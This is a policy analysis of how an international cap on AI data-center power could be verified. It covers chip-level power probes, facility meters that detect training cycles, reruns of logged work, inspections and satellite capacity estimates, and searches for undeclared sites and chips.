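For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces while the chip trained or ran 17 open-weight language models or did one of 25 other things, including sitting idle. A classifier then sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The most recognizable part of training was the dip in power draw when the chip updates the model's parameters, which happens because memory speed limits that step.

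The result is strong for one chip, but the test was very different from a frontier training run. The models had 4 to 21 billion parameters and fit on a single H200, so the chip never had to wait for others. The probe also has to be at the chip itself, so full coverage of Meta's cluster would require about 83,000 probes, though a random sample might be enough to detect a run that used much of the site.

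A facility meter would be far less intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the repeating cycle of training iterations in the total power draw of a simulated data center. The cycle's frequency drifts because every iteration waits for the slowest chip, so they borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a tone as its pitch changes. They tested it on 200 simulated five-minute recordings with a large training run and 200 with a large inference job in its place. The large job used 90 percent of the computing power in every recording, and small training and fine-tuning jobs used the rest. The method detected at least 96 percent of the large training runs and gave false alarms in 1 percent of the recordings without one.

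A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so that rate means about three false alarms a day at a site that only serves users. In the simulations, a test that combined successive recordings raised a false alarm at only 3 of 2,000 compliant sites over a whole day.

The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second, since a longer average blends the high and low phases together. With one-second averages, the detection rate fell to 32 percent. Ordinary records are too slow, so inspectors would have to install their own meters. Choukse and colleagues write that utilities compare planned with actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, and the rack readings that Meta logs are one-second averages.

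The weakest point is the simulated data. The training data come from a model in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). That model is based on published measurements, but none from the newest data centers, whose owners have not released any. Kimpson and colleagues simulated the inference data themselves and have not compared them with real traces. The 96 percent figure is a good reason to run the experiment at a real site, but it should not go into a treaty yet.

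### Smoothing, mixed work and reinforcement learning

At a real site, the cycle may not reach the meter, because grid operators want it removed. Power swings at this speed can make long transmission lines oscillate, and faster ones can damage the shafts of power-plant turbines. Choukse and colleagues give 0.1 to 20 cycles per second as an example of a range that a utility might restrict, which includes the entire range that the facility-meter method searches, 0.3 to 1.7. According to *EasyRider*, grid operators have already turned down some data centers over the instability that training can cause.

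Developers have three ways to smooth the load, and all of them weaken the signal:

- **Filler work.** Software gives the chips pointless calculations whenever the real job pauses. Ardestani and colleagues report that Meta's version removed the training pulses completely and cost less than 3 percent of performance.
- **A power floor in the chip.** The GB200 has a setting that stops its power from falling too far. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, a floor at 90 percent of the chip's rated power increased energy use by 10.5 percent.
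- **Energy storage.** Batteries or capacitors in the rack charge during the pauses and discharge during the computing, so the grid sees a gradual change.

If a developer smooths its power draw with storage, an inspector could put the meter between the storage and the chips. Moving the meter would not help against filler work or power floors, because they flatten the chips' own draw. But both waste electricity, so a cap on average power would push developers toward storage, which inspectors can get around.

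A developer who wanted to hide a run could also alter its power pattern on purpose, usually at some cost in speed or learning.

Mixed work makes training even harder to identify from a site's power draw. The combined draw of ten equal jobs with unrelated cycles swings only about a third as much as that of one job using the same total power. Inference can have a regular cycle too. Kimpson and colleagues mention servers that only process incoming prompts, and large batches of offline queries, either of which might look like training. If the site is allowed to fine-tune existing models or train small ones, an alarm is weak evidence of frontier training, because the method also detects those cycles and doesn't measure the size of a run.

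Reinforcement learning is the hardest kind of training to single out because much of it is inference. The model writes many attempts at a problem, which is the same work as answering users. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

A rough calculation shows how much of the chips' time generating attempts can take. A model needs about two operations per parameter to generate a token (a word or part of a word) and about six to learn from one. Suppose the chips reach 40 percent utilization while learning but only 10 percent while generating, because generating one token at a time leaves them waiting for data from memory. Generation then takes 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20 units of time for every 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15 units of learning, or 57 percent of the total. If the developer discards half the attempts before the model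 learns from them, the share rises to 73 percent. The utilization figures are invented, and real systems vary a lot, but a run like this could easily look more like a busy chatbot than pretraining.

It also makes the law harder to write. In the same example, generation accounts for 25 percent of the operations, or 40 percent if the developer discards half the attempts. A treaty that limits the operations in a training run has to specify whether generation counts.

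### How developers divide their compute

Final training runs, which produce the models that companies release, seem to use a small part of developers' compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million on final runs. The rest went to experiments, basic research and generating training data.

Anthropic's compute spending is the best documented for 2025. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference, a 60 to 40 split. If a tenth of the research compute went to final training runs, as it did at OpenAI in 2024, those runs used about 6 percent of Anthropic's total. OpenAI's split may have been similar in 2025. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research compute that year, and a later Epoch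 AI estimate implies a total compute budget of around $17 billion.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that inference takes 80 to 90 percent of AI computing power, at least at the leading developers. The claim might still hold for the industry as a whole. In May 2026, Epoch AI tentatively estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the top five developers together probably used less than half. If all five divided their compute as Anthropic did, their final training runs took at most about 3 percent of the world total.

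That 3 percent comes from two companies' finances, and spending is only a rough guide to power use. The share could also grow. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger final runs after GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

Anthropic projected a much larger share for training. In July 2025, it expected a single frontier training run to need a 2 GW data center in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. With a handful of American companies competing, it estimated that frontier training would need 20 to 25 GW by 2028, out of at least 50 GW for all AI in the United States. It added that many people expected inference to need at least as much power as training.

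The two pictures are compatible because Anthropic counts the capacity of sites large enough for the biggest run. A site that spent three months of the year on that run could do other work for the remaining nine, so the run would use only a quarter of its annual capacity. The projection also comes from a company that was asking for faster permits, and it now looks high, since the largest site that Epoch AI tracks for mid-2028 should have less than half the projected 5 GW.

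### Who loses power first

A developer can protect its final training runs from almost any cap because they need so little of the total. Suppose a developer has 1,000 MW of IT power and divides it as Anthropic seems to have done in 2025. A national cap then cuts its allowance to 700 MW or 300 MW.

| Use | No cap | 700 MW, equal cuts | 700 MW, service cut first | 300 MW, service cut first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
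| Serving users | 400 MW | 280 MW | 100 MW | 0 MW |
| Experiments and other research | 540 MW | 378 MW | 540 MW | 240 MW |
| Final training runs | 60 MW | 42 MW | 60 MW | 60 MW |

With 700 MW, the developer can keep all its research and training by cutting service by three quarters. With 300 MW, it has to end service and cut more than half of its experiments, but the final runs continue as before. If it put all 300 MW into one run, that run would have five times the power that final runs had before the cap.

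Most companies would not go that far because they would lose too much revenue. Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference that brought in $4.5 billion, and a company that cut service by three quarters could lose most of its income from it. A cap would also make service more profitable per megawatt. Demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so developers could raise their prices.

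On the other hand, leading developers already rely on investors to pay for research. Anthropic's optimistic projection for 2025 was a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, taxes and depreciation. A company that thinks its future depends on its next model would probably drop free users and cheap plans before delaying that model. It could also rent chips from the many other owners, leaving less computing power for their customers. A government running its own program would have even less reason to protect ordinary users. So users would probably bear much of the cut at first, although the agreement was meant to restrain developers.

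### Limiting research and deployment as well

Supporters of a power cap can reply that final training runs are the wrong target. If most research compute goes to experiments, a limit on the size of training runs would not restrict most research, while a power cap would apply to all of it. The cap would also limit how many copies of a finished model can run at once, including copies that do AI research.

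AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, predicts that a leading company will devote 35 percent of its compute to research experiments, 20 percent to generating training data and 5 to 10 percent to running the AI systems that do the research. Training runs and outside customers would get about 20 percent each. If the forecast is right, a tight cap would force a company to choose between these uses, and using more compute for AI systems that do research would leave less for the rest.

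Some proposals are meant to restrict more than frontier training. The post on Continuations is mainly about AI improving itself, the limits on cluster speed in *A Narrow Path* apply regardless of what the chips are used for, and the Moratorium Act covers the operation of AI models as well as their development. For these purposes, it does little harm that a power cap treats running models the same as training them.

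The reply is a convincing case for slowing AI as a whole. It does not help an agreement meant to prevent any model above a certain size, because the developer chooses what to give up and can give up that model last. A government that wanted to spare hospitals and schools that use AI would also need a way to tell their use from other uses.

### Reports by compute providers and reruns

The companies that run the data centers already have much of the missing information. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud companies could tell large-scale training from inference, and measure how much compute each job used, with billing records and basic technical data that they mostly collect already. A treaty could require them to report the type of job and the compute used for every large customer. The American executive order that the paper uses as its example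 required cloud companies only to identify their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a highly capable model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Reports are less reliable when the provider and the developer are the same company, as at Google and Meta. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover internal use as well, but such a company would be reporting on itself.

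Inspectors could check the reports by rerunning samples of the declared work. The operator would log each job and regularly save copies of any model in training. Inspectors would then rerun random stretches of the logged work on hardware they trust. Rerunning training from one saved copy should produce the next, and rerunning inference should reproduce the logged answers, apart from small rounding differences. If 5 percent of the logged stretches were false, a random sample of 60 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

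Reruns can confirm the declared work, but they can't rule out work the operator left out of the log. The log therefore has to account for all the chips' time, and power readings can help check that it does. Idle chips draw perhaps a fifth to a quarter of their full power. If the log showed a third of the chips idle and the rest fully busy, total draw should be about a quarter below its maximum. A higher reading would need an explanation. The comparison is rough, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that total energy use puts only a weak limit on how much computation a site did.

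Developers would resist reruns more than they would any meter, because inspectors would need the model, the code and some of the data, which are a company's most valuable secrets. The logs would also contain users' conversations. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted even while a chip processes it, will eventually let customers prove facts about a job without revealing its contents, but they say it needs more research.

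## Checking the declared capacity of a known site

Inspectors can confirm how many megawatts a site can use without seeing its model, code or logs. For the invented campus, with a declared 280 MW of IT power and 350 MW in total, the process has five steps: the declaration itself, a comparison with other people's records, a count on site, sealed meters and repeat visits. Each step depends on different people, so a false declaration requires more accomplices with each step.

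### From the declaration to the meters

The owner starts by submitting a diagram of the power supply from the grid connection to the racks, a floor plan, and a list of transformers, generators, batteries and cooling units with their ratings and serial numbers. The list should mark the spares. This step needs only the owner's cooperation and proves nothing by itself, but it commits the owner to details that inspectors can test. It also exposes careless lies, since an owner who declares 280 MW of IT power has to explain a cooling plant built for 500 MW. Strict definitions prevent honest mistakes. For example, Nvidia's GB200 combines two B200 chips, but Epoch AI finds that people who write "50,000 GB200 chips" usually mean 50,000 B200s, not 100,000.

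Next, inspectors compare the declaration with the utility's contract and bills, the permits, and the equipment suppliers' records. An owner who left a transformer off the declaration would need its manufacturer to leave it out of its records too. A government can tell its own utilities and permit offices what to report, so foreign suppliers' records are the most useful. Some records will also be missing or out of date. Colossus 2 had no utility supply in May 2026, according to Cleanview, which tracks data-center construction, so utility records would have shown no load. Building permits for the third and fourth buildings at Stargate Abilene gave March 2026 as the completion date, but in June Crusoe, the company building the site, reported that the buildings were still not online, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

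Inspectors then visit the site, read the rating plate on each piece of equipment, and follow the cables and pipes to see what supplies what. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately, but the owner and the host government have to let the inspectors in. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, is a precedent. It provided for 18 inspections a year, limited to tasks such as counting the warheads on deployed missiles (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*).

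The count exposes unlisted equipment and false ratings, and shows which part of the supply limits the site. If the campus has working transformers for 400 MW, they could support 320 MW of computing at a PUE of 1.25. If the wiring in the halls can carry only 280 MW, the declaration is correct, but the owner could add 40 MW by rewiring the halls if the cooling could handle it.

To learn how much power the site draws, inspectors need a sealed meter on every grid line, every on-site generator and any large battery. Abilene has 360 MW of gas turbine capacity as well as its grid connection, according to Cleanview. Metering only the grid connection there could miss enough power for about 310,000 H100-equivalents.

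Wasil and colleagues suggest the IAEA's tamper-evident seals as a model. Each seal has a unique identifier, and inspectors examine the seals on later visits. A seal can show that someone has opened a meter, but not that someone has run a cable around it. Inspectors can catch most bypasses by also metering the halls and the cooling plant. If these use more power than the metered feeds supply, the diagram is missing a feed.

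Metering requires the owner's cooperation all year and the utility's during installation. Meters may also need more development before a state would rely on them to check another state. Baker and colleagues list suitable sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures among the things engineers still have to design or find among existing products. Even a meter that no one has tampered with can be off by 0.5 percent, a common accuracy class for billing meters. On 350 MW, that is 1.75 MW, enough to power about 1,400 H100-equivalents.

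Inspectors have to return because sites can grow quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, that site grew from 35 to 139 MW of IT power in about three weeks in the summer of 2024. Inspectors should visit after every new building goes up, and some visits should come at short notice, because an owner could rent generators and coolers and send them away before an announced inspection. The host government has to permit these short-notice visits in advance. Wasil and colleagues mention that the chemical weapons treaty allows short-notice inspections in response to suspicions, and that START I, an earlier nuclear treaty, allowed continuous monitoring of certain facilities.

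### How Epoch AI estimates capacity from outside

Inspectors can arrive with their own estimate of a site's capacity. Epoch AI makes such estimates without entering the sites:

1. Analysts collect satellite images. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to date land clearing and roof construction, but counting the fans on a cooling unit takes pixels of 30 cm or less.
2. They identify the type of cooling, count the units and fans, and measure the fans' diameter and the floor space of each unit.
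3. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products converts these features into megawatts of cooling per unit.
4. The analysts multiply by the number of units, then divide by an overhead for the heat from power supplies and lighting. This gives IT power. Multiplying IT power by the peak PUE gives the power of the whole facility.
5. They compare the result with permits, company statements and, where someone has published it, the number of chips. Chips multiplied by server power per chip, plus 14 percent for other equipment, give a second estimate of IT power. Epoch AI trusts this one more, but can make it less often.
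6. If the chips are unknown, the analysts infer the likely model from what the owner had bought by the previous quarter. They divide IT power by the power each chip needs and convert the total to H100-equivalents.

Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A treaty organization could therefore afford to watch every declared site.

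The cooling model is the least certain part. Product specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be half or twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were closer, at 77 to 118 percent of that figure. However, Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same data, so this is not an independent test.

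Capacity estimates based on cooling equipment can closely match figures from permits and company filings. One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, from which the model calculates 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which is 211.7 MW by the industry's standard conversion. At Colossus 2, analysts counted 121 chillers in September 2025, enough for about 200 MW. SpaceX's stock-market filing gives about 210 MW for the first group of servers there, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

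The worst error came from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were actually air-cooled condensers. An inspector on the ground could have read the type off the rating plate.

### The Abilene site, worked through

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives enough detail to follow an estimate from power to compute. Crusoe reported 103 MW of IT power per building. Epoch AI puts the power of a whole building at 147 MW, which implies a peak PUE of about 1.43. It estimates that the first building has 50,000 Nvidia chips, which works out to 2.06 kW of IT power per chip, including each chip's share of the other equipment. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, each building has 127,000 H100-equivalents. The eight buildings together have 824 MW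 of IT power and just over a million H100-equivalents.

The electrical equipment is consistent with the total. Eight buildings at 147 MW each would draw 1,176 MW, and the site has one substation of 200 MW and another of 1 GW. In September 2025, however, only the smaller substation was ready. Epoch AI judged it large enough for the first two buildings, although by its own figures they would draw 294 MW at full load. Gas turbines may have covered the difference, or the buildings may have run below full load. Satellite images don't show which, but an inspector could find out from the diagrams and meter readings.

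The company statements behind the estimate are also less independent than they look. In September 2026, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW. That is exactly six times Crusoe's per-building figure, so Oracle was probably repeating the design capacity rather than reporting a new measurement. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings. Epoch AI counts them as operational from November 1 because they seemed to be progressing at the same pace as an earlier building, so a quarter of the 824 MW depends on that comparison.

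These companies were also not trying to hide anything, since they usually want investors and customers to know how large their sites are. Under a cap, some owners would want a site to look small. Epoch AI's record of accuracy is encouraging, but nobody has tested the method against an owner who disguises the cooling equipment.

### Cooling as a second measure

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat, so the cooling plant limits the load the site can sustain. If the coolers can remove 300 MW from the halls, the equipment inside can't use 320 MW for long without overheating. Stored cold water allows short peaks above that limit. A tank of about 860 cubic meters could absorb an extra 10 MW for an hour while warming by 10 °C, but the operator would then have to cool the water again.

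Inspectors can also measure the heat to find out why a meter reading is above the declared maximum. Undeclared computers would heat the halls, while most of the extra heat from inefficient coolers would go straight outdoors. If water carries away 280 MW and warms by 10 °C in the halls, about 6,700 liters flow through every second. Another 24 MW of computers would raise the temperature of the same flow by almost 0.9 °C, which good sensors can detect. Inspectors would have to seal these sensors too.

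Counting coolers from outside works best against an owner who overstates capacity. In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 was the world's first gigawatt training cluster, but satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling, as Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported. An owner under a cap, however, would be tempted to understate its capacity, and surplus cooling doesn't prove that it did. If the owner declares 200 MW and the images show cooling for 350 MW, the other 150 MW might be spare.

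The surplus can be large. The Omaha building has 210.5 MW of cooling, but Epoch AI puts the IT power of each finished building there at only 79 MW. Spare towers or room for hotter chips might explain the difference. An inspector who treated the cooling capacity as the load would accuse Google of using more than twice as much power as it probably does. Inspectors could tighten the limit by sealing the valves or switches of declared spares. An owner who needed a spare would break the seal and report it.

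Cooling capacity can also appear too small for a site's estimated IT power. Epoch AI calculated that by June 2026 the cooling at Colossus 2 could support about 850 MW of IT power, and its generators about 900 MW. It nevertheless settled on 946 MW, derived from the company's figures for server power, and treated the two lower figures as support. That is reasonable for a public database with a wide margin of error, but a treaty inspector should ask how the site would cool the remaining 96 MW. The analysts may have missed some coolers, or the servers may not have been able to run at full power.

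Water cooling makes a site's capacity harder to estimate from outside. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and a plant that releases its heat into a river may need no large fans. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet they can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Inspectors on site can follow the pipes and read the ratings of the pumps and heat exchangers.

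An analyst who counts only equipment can also mistake an unfinished hall for a working one. The third building at Abilene appeared to have all its cooling in mid-January 2026, but Epoch AI estimates that it began operating in late May, and it may have been even later, based on Crusoe's June statement. The images sometimes show that cooling is running, though not how hard. At Huawei's Horinger site in China, analysts look for colored blurs from moving fans and for water vapor above the towers, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

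Even a running hall may have empty racks. Epoch AI estimates 170 MW of IT power at Horinger, given a reported occupancy of 76 percent. With full racks, the same halls would use about 220 MW, which is the relevant figure for a cap on rated IT load.

A data center's heat is also detectable outside its fence. The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* reports that Arizona State University researchers found air downwind of data centers around Phoenix averaged 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer than air upwind. Wind and sunshine vary too much for such readings to measure a site's load to within a few megawatts, but they could help confirm that a supposedly idle site was running.

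### What inspectors would learn about the owner

States may accept power checks more readily than other kinds of inspection because a power meter reveals so little. It does not record models, code, customers or their questions. Checks closer to the chips reveal more:

| Check | What inspectors could learn | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter, one reading every 15 minutes | how much electricity the site uses and when | no information about the chips or their work |
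| Power meter, two readings per second | also, perhaps, whether a large training run is under way | batteries and filler work can hide the pattern |
| Network taps | the data that chips send each other | the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Security features in the chips | records of what each chip has done | unsolved security problems, and owners may have to replace some chips |

The last two rows follow Baker and colleagues, who want a device to analyze such data and give inspectors an answer without showing them the data. Each side would first have to trust the device. A meter outside the computer halls is easier to trust, because both sides can take an identical one apart and the meter isn't connected to the network that carries the owner's secrets.

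Power readings still have commercial and military value. A rival would learn from them how fast a site is filling up and how busy it is, and could spot an outage from a sudden drop. If the agreement limits only megawatts, the meter can record 15-minute totals and discard the faster readings. Inspectors would then lose the best power signal for recognizing training, so the parties have to decide before installation whether they want that signal or the added confidentiality.

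The visits are more intrusive than the meters. Inspectors who count transformers and coolers learn where a site is vulnerable to sabotage, and those who enter the halls may see which chips the owner has and how they are connected. Wasil and colleagues warn that governments may see inspections as a threat to privacy and sovereignty, and suggest limiting access to what inspectors need to rule out a violation. For a power cap, that could mean letting them into the electrical rooms and cooling plant but not the halls that hold the racks. Owners could accept this more easily, but inspectors would have to rely on the building's electrical and cooling limits and could not count the chips inside.

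## Finding sites that were not declared

Inspectors can't read a rating plate or seal a meter at a site they don't know about. A party that meant to break a power cap would probably not declare the new site, so the other parties would have to find it themselves. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations advisory brief, treats this as manageable because large-scale AI development takes a lot of physical equipment, often in large clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten studied how large a site has to be for outsiders to find it. They conclude that as limits get stricter, finding hidden sites will become infeasible before a treaty's other two tasks, watching known sites and tracking new chips. Small sites are hard to find because so many ordinary buildings look like them.

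### How a site looks at three sizes

Analysts at Epoch AI recognize AI data centers in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. Koopmanschap and Barten concentrate on the cooling and compare three sizes of site, at 1 kW per H100-equivalent:

| Size | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is common | Data centers worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
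| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | very large buildings | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices | no separate estimate |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | a few small outdoor units | 43% of US commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A 10 MW data center needs a lot of cooling for its size. Its computers fit into about 2,000 square meters, less than a third of a soccer field. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do. A row of cooling towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to justify a closer look.

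At 1 MW, the mismatch disappears because the site needs only one or two air-cooled chillers, about as many as a hospital might have. An air-cooled chiller is a long box on a roof or a concrete pad, and one rated at 300 refrigeration tons removes about 1 MW of heat. At 100 kW, the whole site fits into a 12-meter shipping container with the kind of air conditioning found behind a shop.

Cooling is a less reliable sign than the table suggests, even at large sites. An analyst who searched only for cooling towers would miss Amazon's standard buildings, even though Amazon isn't trying to hide them.

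Infrared images could help find undeclared sites. Wasil and colleagues expect the heat of large computing sites to be hard to mask. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images from space, published a 3.5-meter-resolution image of a bitcoin miner's data center in Rockdale, Texas. The image shows the site's cooling systems and substations, but this is one of the largest data centers in the United States, and its location was already known. At that resolution, a 12-meter container would be three or four pixels long and less than one pixel wide.

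Aircraft and drones can take much sharper pictures than satellites, and from the side as well as from above. But unlike satellites, they need permission to fly over, and a state with a hidden site can refuse it. Sensors for vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be close to the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country.

### The evidence for the 10 MW line

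The claim that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 MW is based on one small, open study. In 2025, Joshua Clymer published a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program found every site in its test above 10 MW and missed all four below (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW).

Koopmanschap and Barten list the misses but not how many sites the program found. If the test included only ten large sites, a program that misses one large site in ten would still find all ten about a third of the time. The four misses also prove little, because a program that finds half of all small sites would miss four in a row one time in 16. The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real detection limit could be well below 10 MW.

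False alarms matter just as much in a search. If a country has a million buildings of a plausible size and the program wrongly flags 1 percent of them, analysts have 10,000 false leads to sort through for one hidden site, which may not have been flagged.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge most of this. They say a single study can show that detection is possible at 10 MW but can't establish the smallest detectable site, and that intelligence agencies may do better than open research. Newer public work mostly covers far larger sites that are already known. For example, the Federation of American Scientists used satellite images to track the growth of hyperscale data centers, the largest kind.

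Epoch AI's catalog is also weaker evidence than it seems, because its analysts usually start from a lead, such as a news story, a rumor or an existing database, and then look for the site in satellite images. If that fails, they search permits and other documents for an address. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that, according to the analysts, some data centers will be too obscure for any such lead. The catalog therefore shows how well outsiders can measure a site that somebody has mentioned, but the owner of an undeclared site hopes nobody will mention it.

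### Searching the utility's records

A utility knows how much power each large customer uses and when. Most commercial buildings use far less at night, but a data center training a model draws nearly the same power around the clock. An office complex that peaks at 10 MW might fall to 3 MW after midnight, while a data center with the same peak would stay near 10 MW. An analyst with the utility's records could list the large customers with flat loads, cross off those whose flat load has a known explanation, and investigate the rest.

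A list of sites with large, flat electrical loads would be long. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023, with 70 percent confidence, that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide had more than 10 MW. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Pilz and Heim warned that this estimate was probably too low because it left out many corporate and Chinese sites. Cryptocurrency mines also have flat loads. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of them in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW and up to 500 MW at a single site. The list would also include aluminum smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, and large hospital and university campuses.

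Most of these are easy to explain, since a smelter takes in ore and sends out metal. The mines and ordinary data centers are harder because they look just like an AI site from the utility's side, so inspectors have to go in. If 20 teams each visited two sites a week, they could inspect 1,325 data centers in about eight months. At the 100 kW level, where Pilz and Heim count 10,000 to 30,000 data centers, the same teams would need between 5 and 15 years. That estimate excludes other sites with a steady load of 100 kW, such as telephone exchanges and shops with large refrigerators. Such a load would not stand out among the millions of mid-size commercial customers in the United States alone.

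Koopmanschap and Barten regard satellite images and power records as independent checks that narrow the search more when combined. That works for a building that looks ordinary but has unusual power records. But the checks aren't fully independent at 1 MW, because hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have both the chillers and the steady load, so neither check would rule them out.

Without access to customer records, an outsider could try the same comparison for a whole country. Wasil and colleagues cite economics research that compared China's electricity use with its reported growth and suggested that the growth figures were too high. They warn that such coarse data may reveal only large violations. A steady 100 MW load uses about 0.9 TWh a year, while the United States uses more than 4,000 TWh. No national statistic is accurate enough to show a difference of 0.02 percent.

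Using utility records also requires the utility's cooperation. A state that had built a hidden site could hand over edited records, so the method works better for a government that suspects a company than for one that suspects another government. Wasil and colleagues mention that states could instead get grid data through espionage.

### Power that never passes a utility meter

If a site generates its own electricity, the utility may have no record of it. This is the main weakness of grid analysis, and it is getting worse because many AI companies now run their own gas plants for reasons unrelated to cheating. A large site without a utility account is therefore no longer suspicious in itself.

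A gas-fired site leaves other traces. At 40 percent efficiency, generating 10 MW takes 25 MW of fuel, or about 57,000 cubic meters of gas a day, which a pipeline company would have on record. The site would also give off two and a half times as much heat as one that bought its power. A treaty that relies on power records should therefore also cover gas deliveries.

Military reactors are a harder case. Scher and Thiergart write that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each with an electrical output they put at tens to low hundreds of megawatts. At 1.2 kW per H100, a 100 MW reactor could supply roughly 80,000 of them, before counting the power needed for cooling. Scher and Thiergart cite these reactors to argue that a determined state could find hundreds of megawatts outside the civilian grid, which they call non-trivial but feasible. They do not claim that anyone plans to use the reactors,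 which power ships, for AI. Foreign inspectors would probably not see the records of such a reactor. Scher and Thiergart also advise governments not to put AI data centers in sensitive military facilities, where verification would be much harder.

Scher and Thiergart don't think power is useful for finding clusters of 5,000 H100s. Such a cluster needs about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes use, and they think a state that already had the chips could probably hide it.

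### Counting the chips nobody can place

A hidden site needs chips, so the number of chips unaccounted for limits how much hidden computing there can be. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million belong to companies that Epoch AI can name. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten have not counted how many of these could be traced, but they expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave "on the order of a million" chips unaccounted for.

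They write of "chips", but the unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* says that Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which makes the total about 20 million. How many megawatts a million H100-equivalents need depends on the chips and on how much of the building one includes:

| Basis | Power per H100-equivalent | One million |
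|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb | 1 kW | 1 GW |
| the chips at Stargate Abilene, with cooling | 1.2 kW | 1.2 GW |
| the world's AI chips in January 2026 | 1.3 kW | 1.3 GW |
| H100s, with network equipment and a PUE of 1.4 | 2 kW | 2 GW |

The third row doubles The Decoder's figure of just over 10 GW for 15 million H100-equivalents, because that figure appears to cover only the chips' rated power. Epoch AI estimates that a whole data center draws roughly twice that.

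The upper bound is therefore 1 to 2 GW, assuming that a million H100-equivalents are missing, that they all work, and that one party has them all. This bound is more useful as a limit on total undeclared capacity than on a single site, because a site that large would rival Colossus 2, the largest in the world, and would be easy to see from space. A million H100-equivalents could instead be split among a hundred sites of 10,000 each, close to the smallest size satellites can find. Working together for 90 days at 40 percent utilization, they could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

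The estimate of one million missing H100-equivalents could easily be wrong. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Google's TPU chips runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, so the uncertainty about this one well-known owner is larger than the whole amount supposedly missing. Some of the compute outside the main list is also known, because the "other" owners include companies such as Tesla, for which Epoch AI has confident estimates.

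Ownership data also doesn't show where chips are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not who uses them. Koopmanschap and Barten found that Epoch AI's catalog of sites covered only 15 percent of the world's chips, and Epoch AI has since estimated that the catalog covers 45 percent of computing capacity. More than half of the world's AI computing is therefore at sites outside the best public catalog. Most of it is surely in ordinary cloud data centers, but a government could order a company with well-documented purchases to move some of its chips to an undeclared site without changing the ownership figures.

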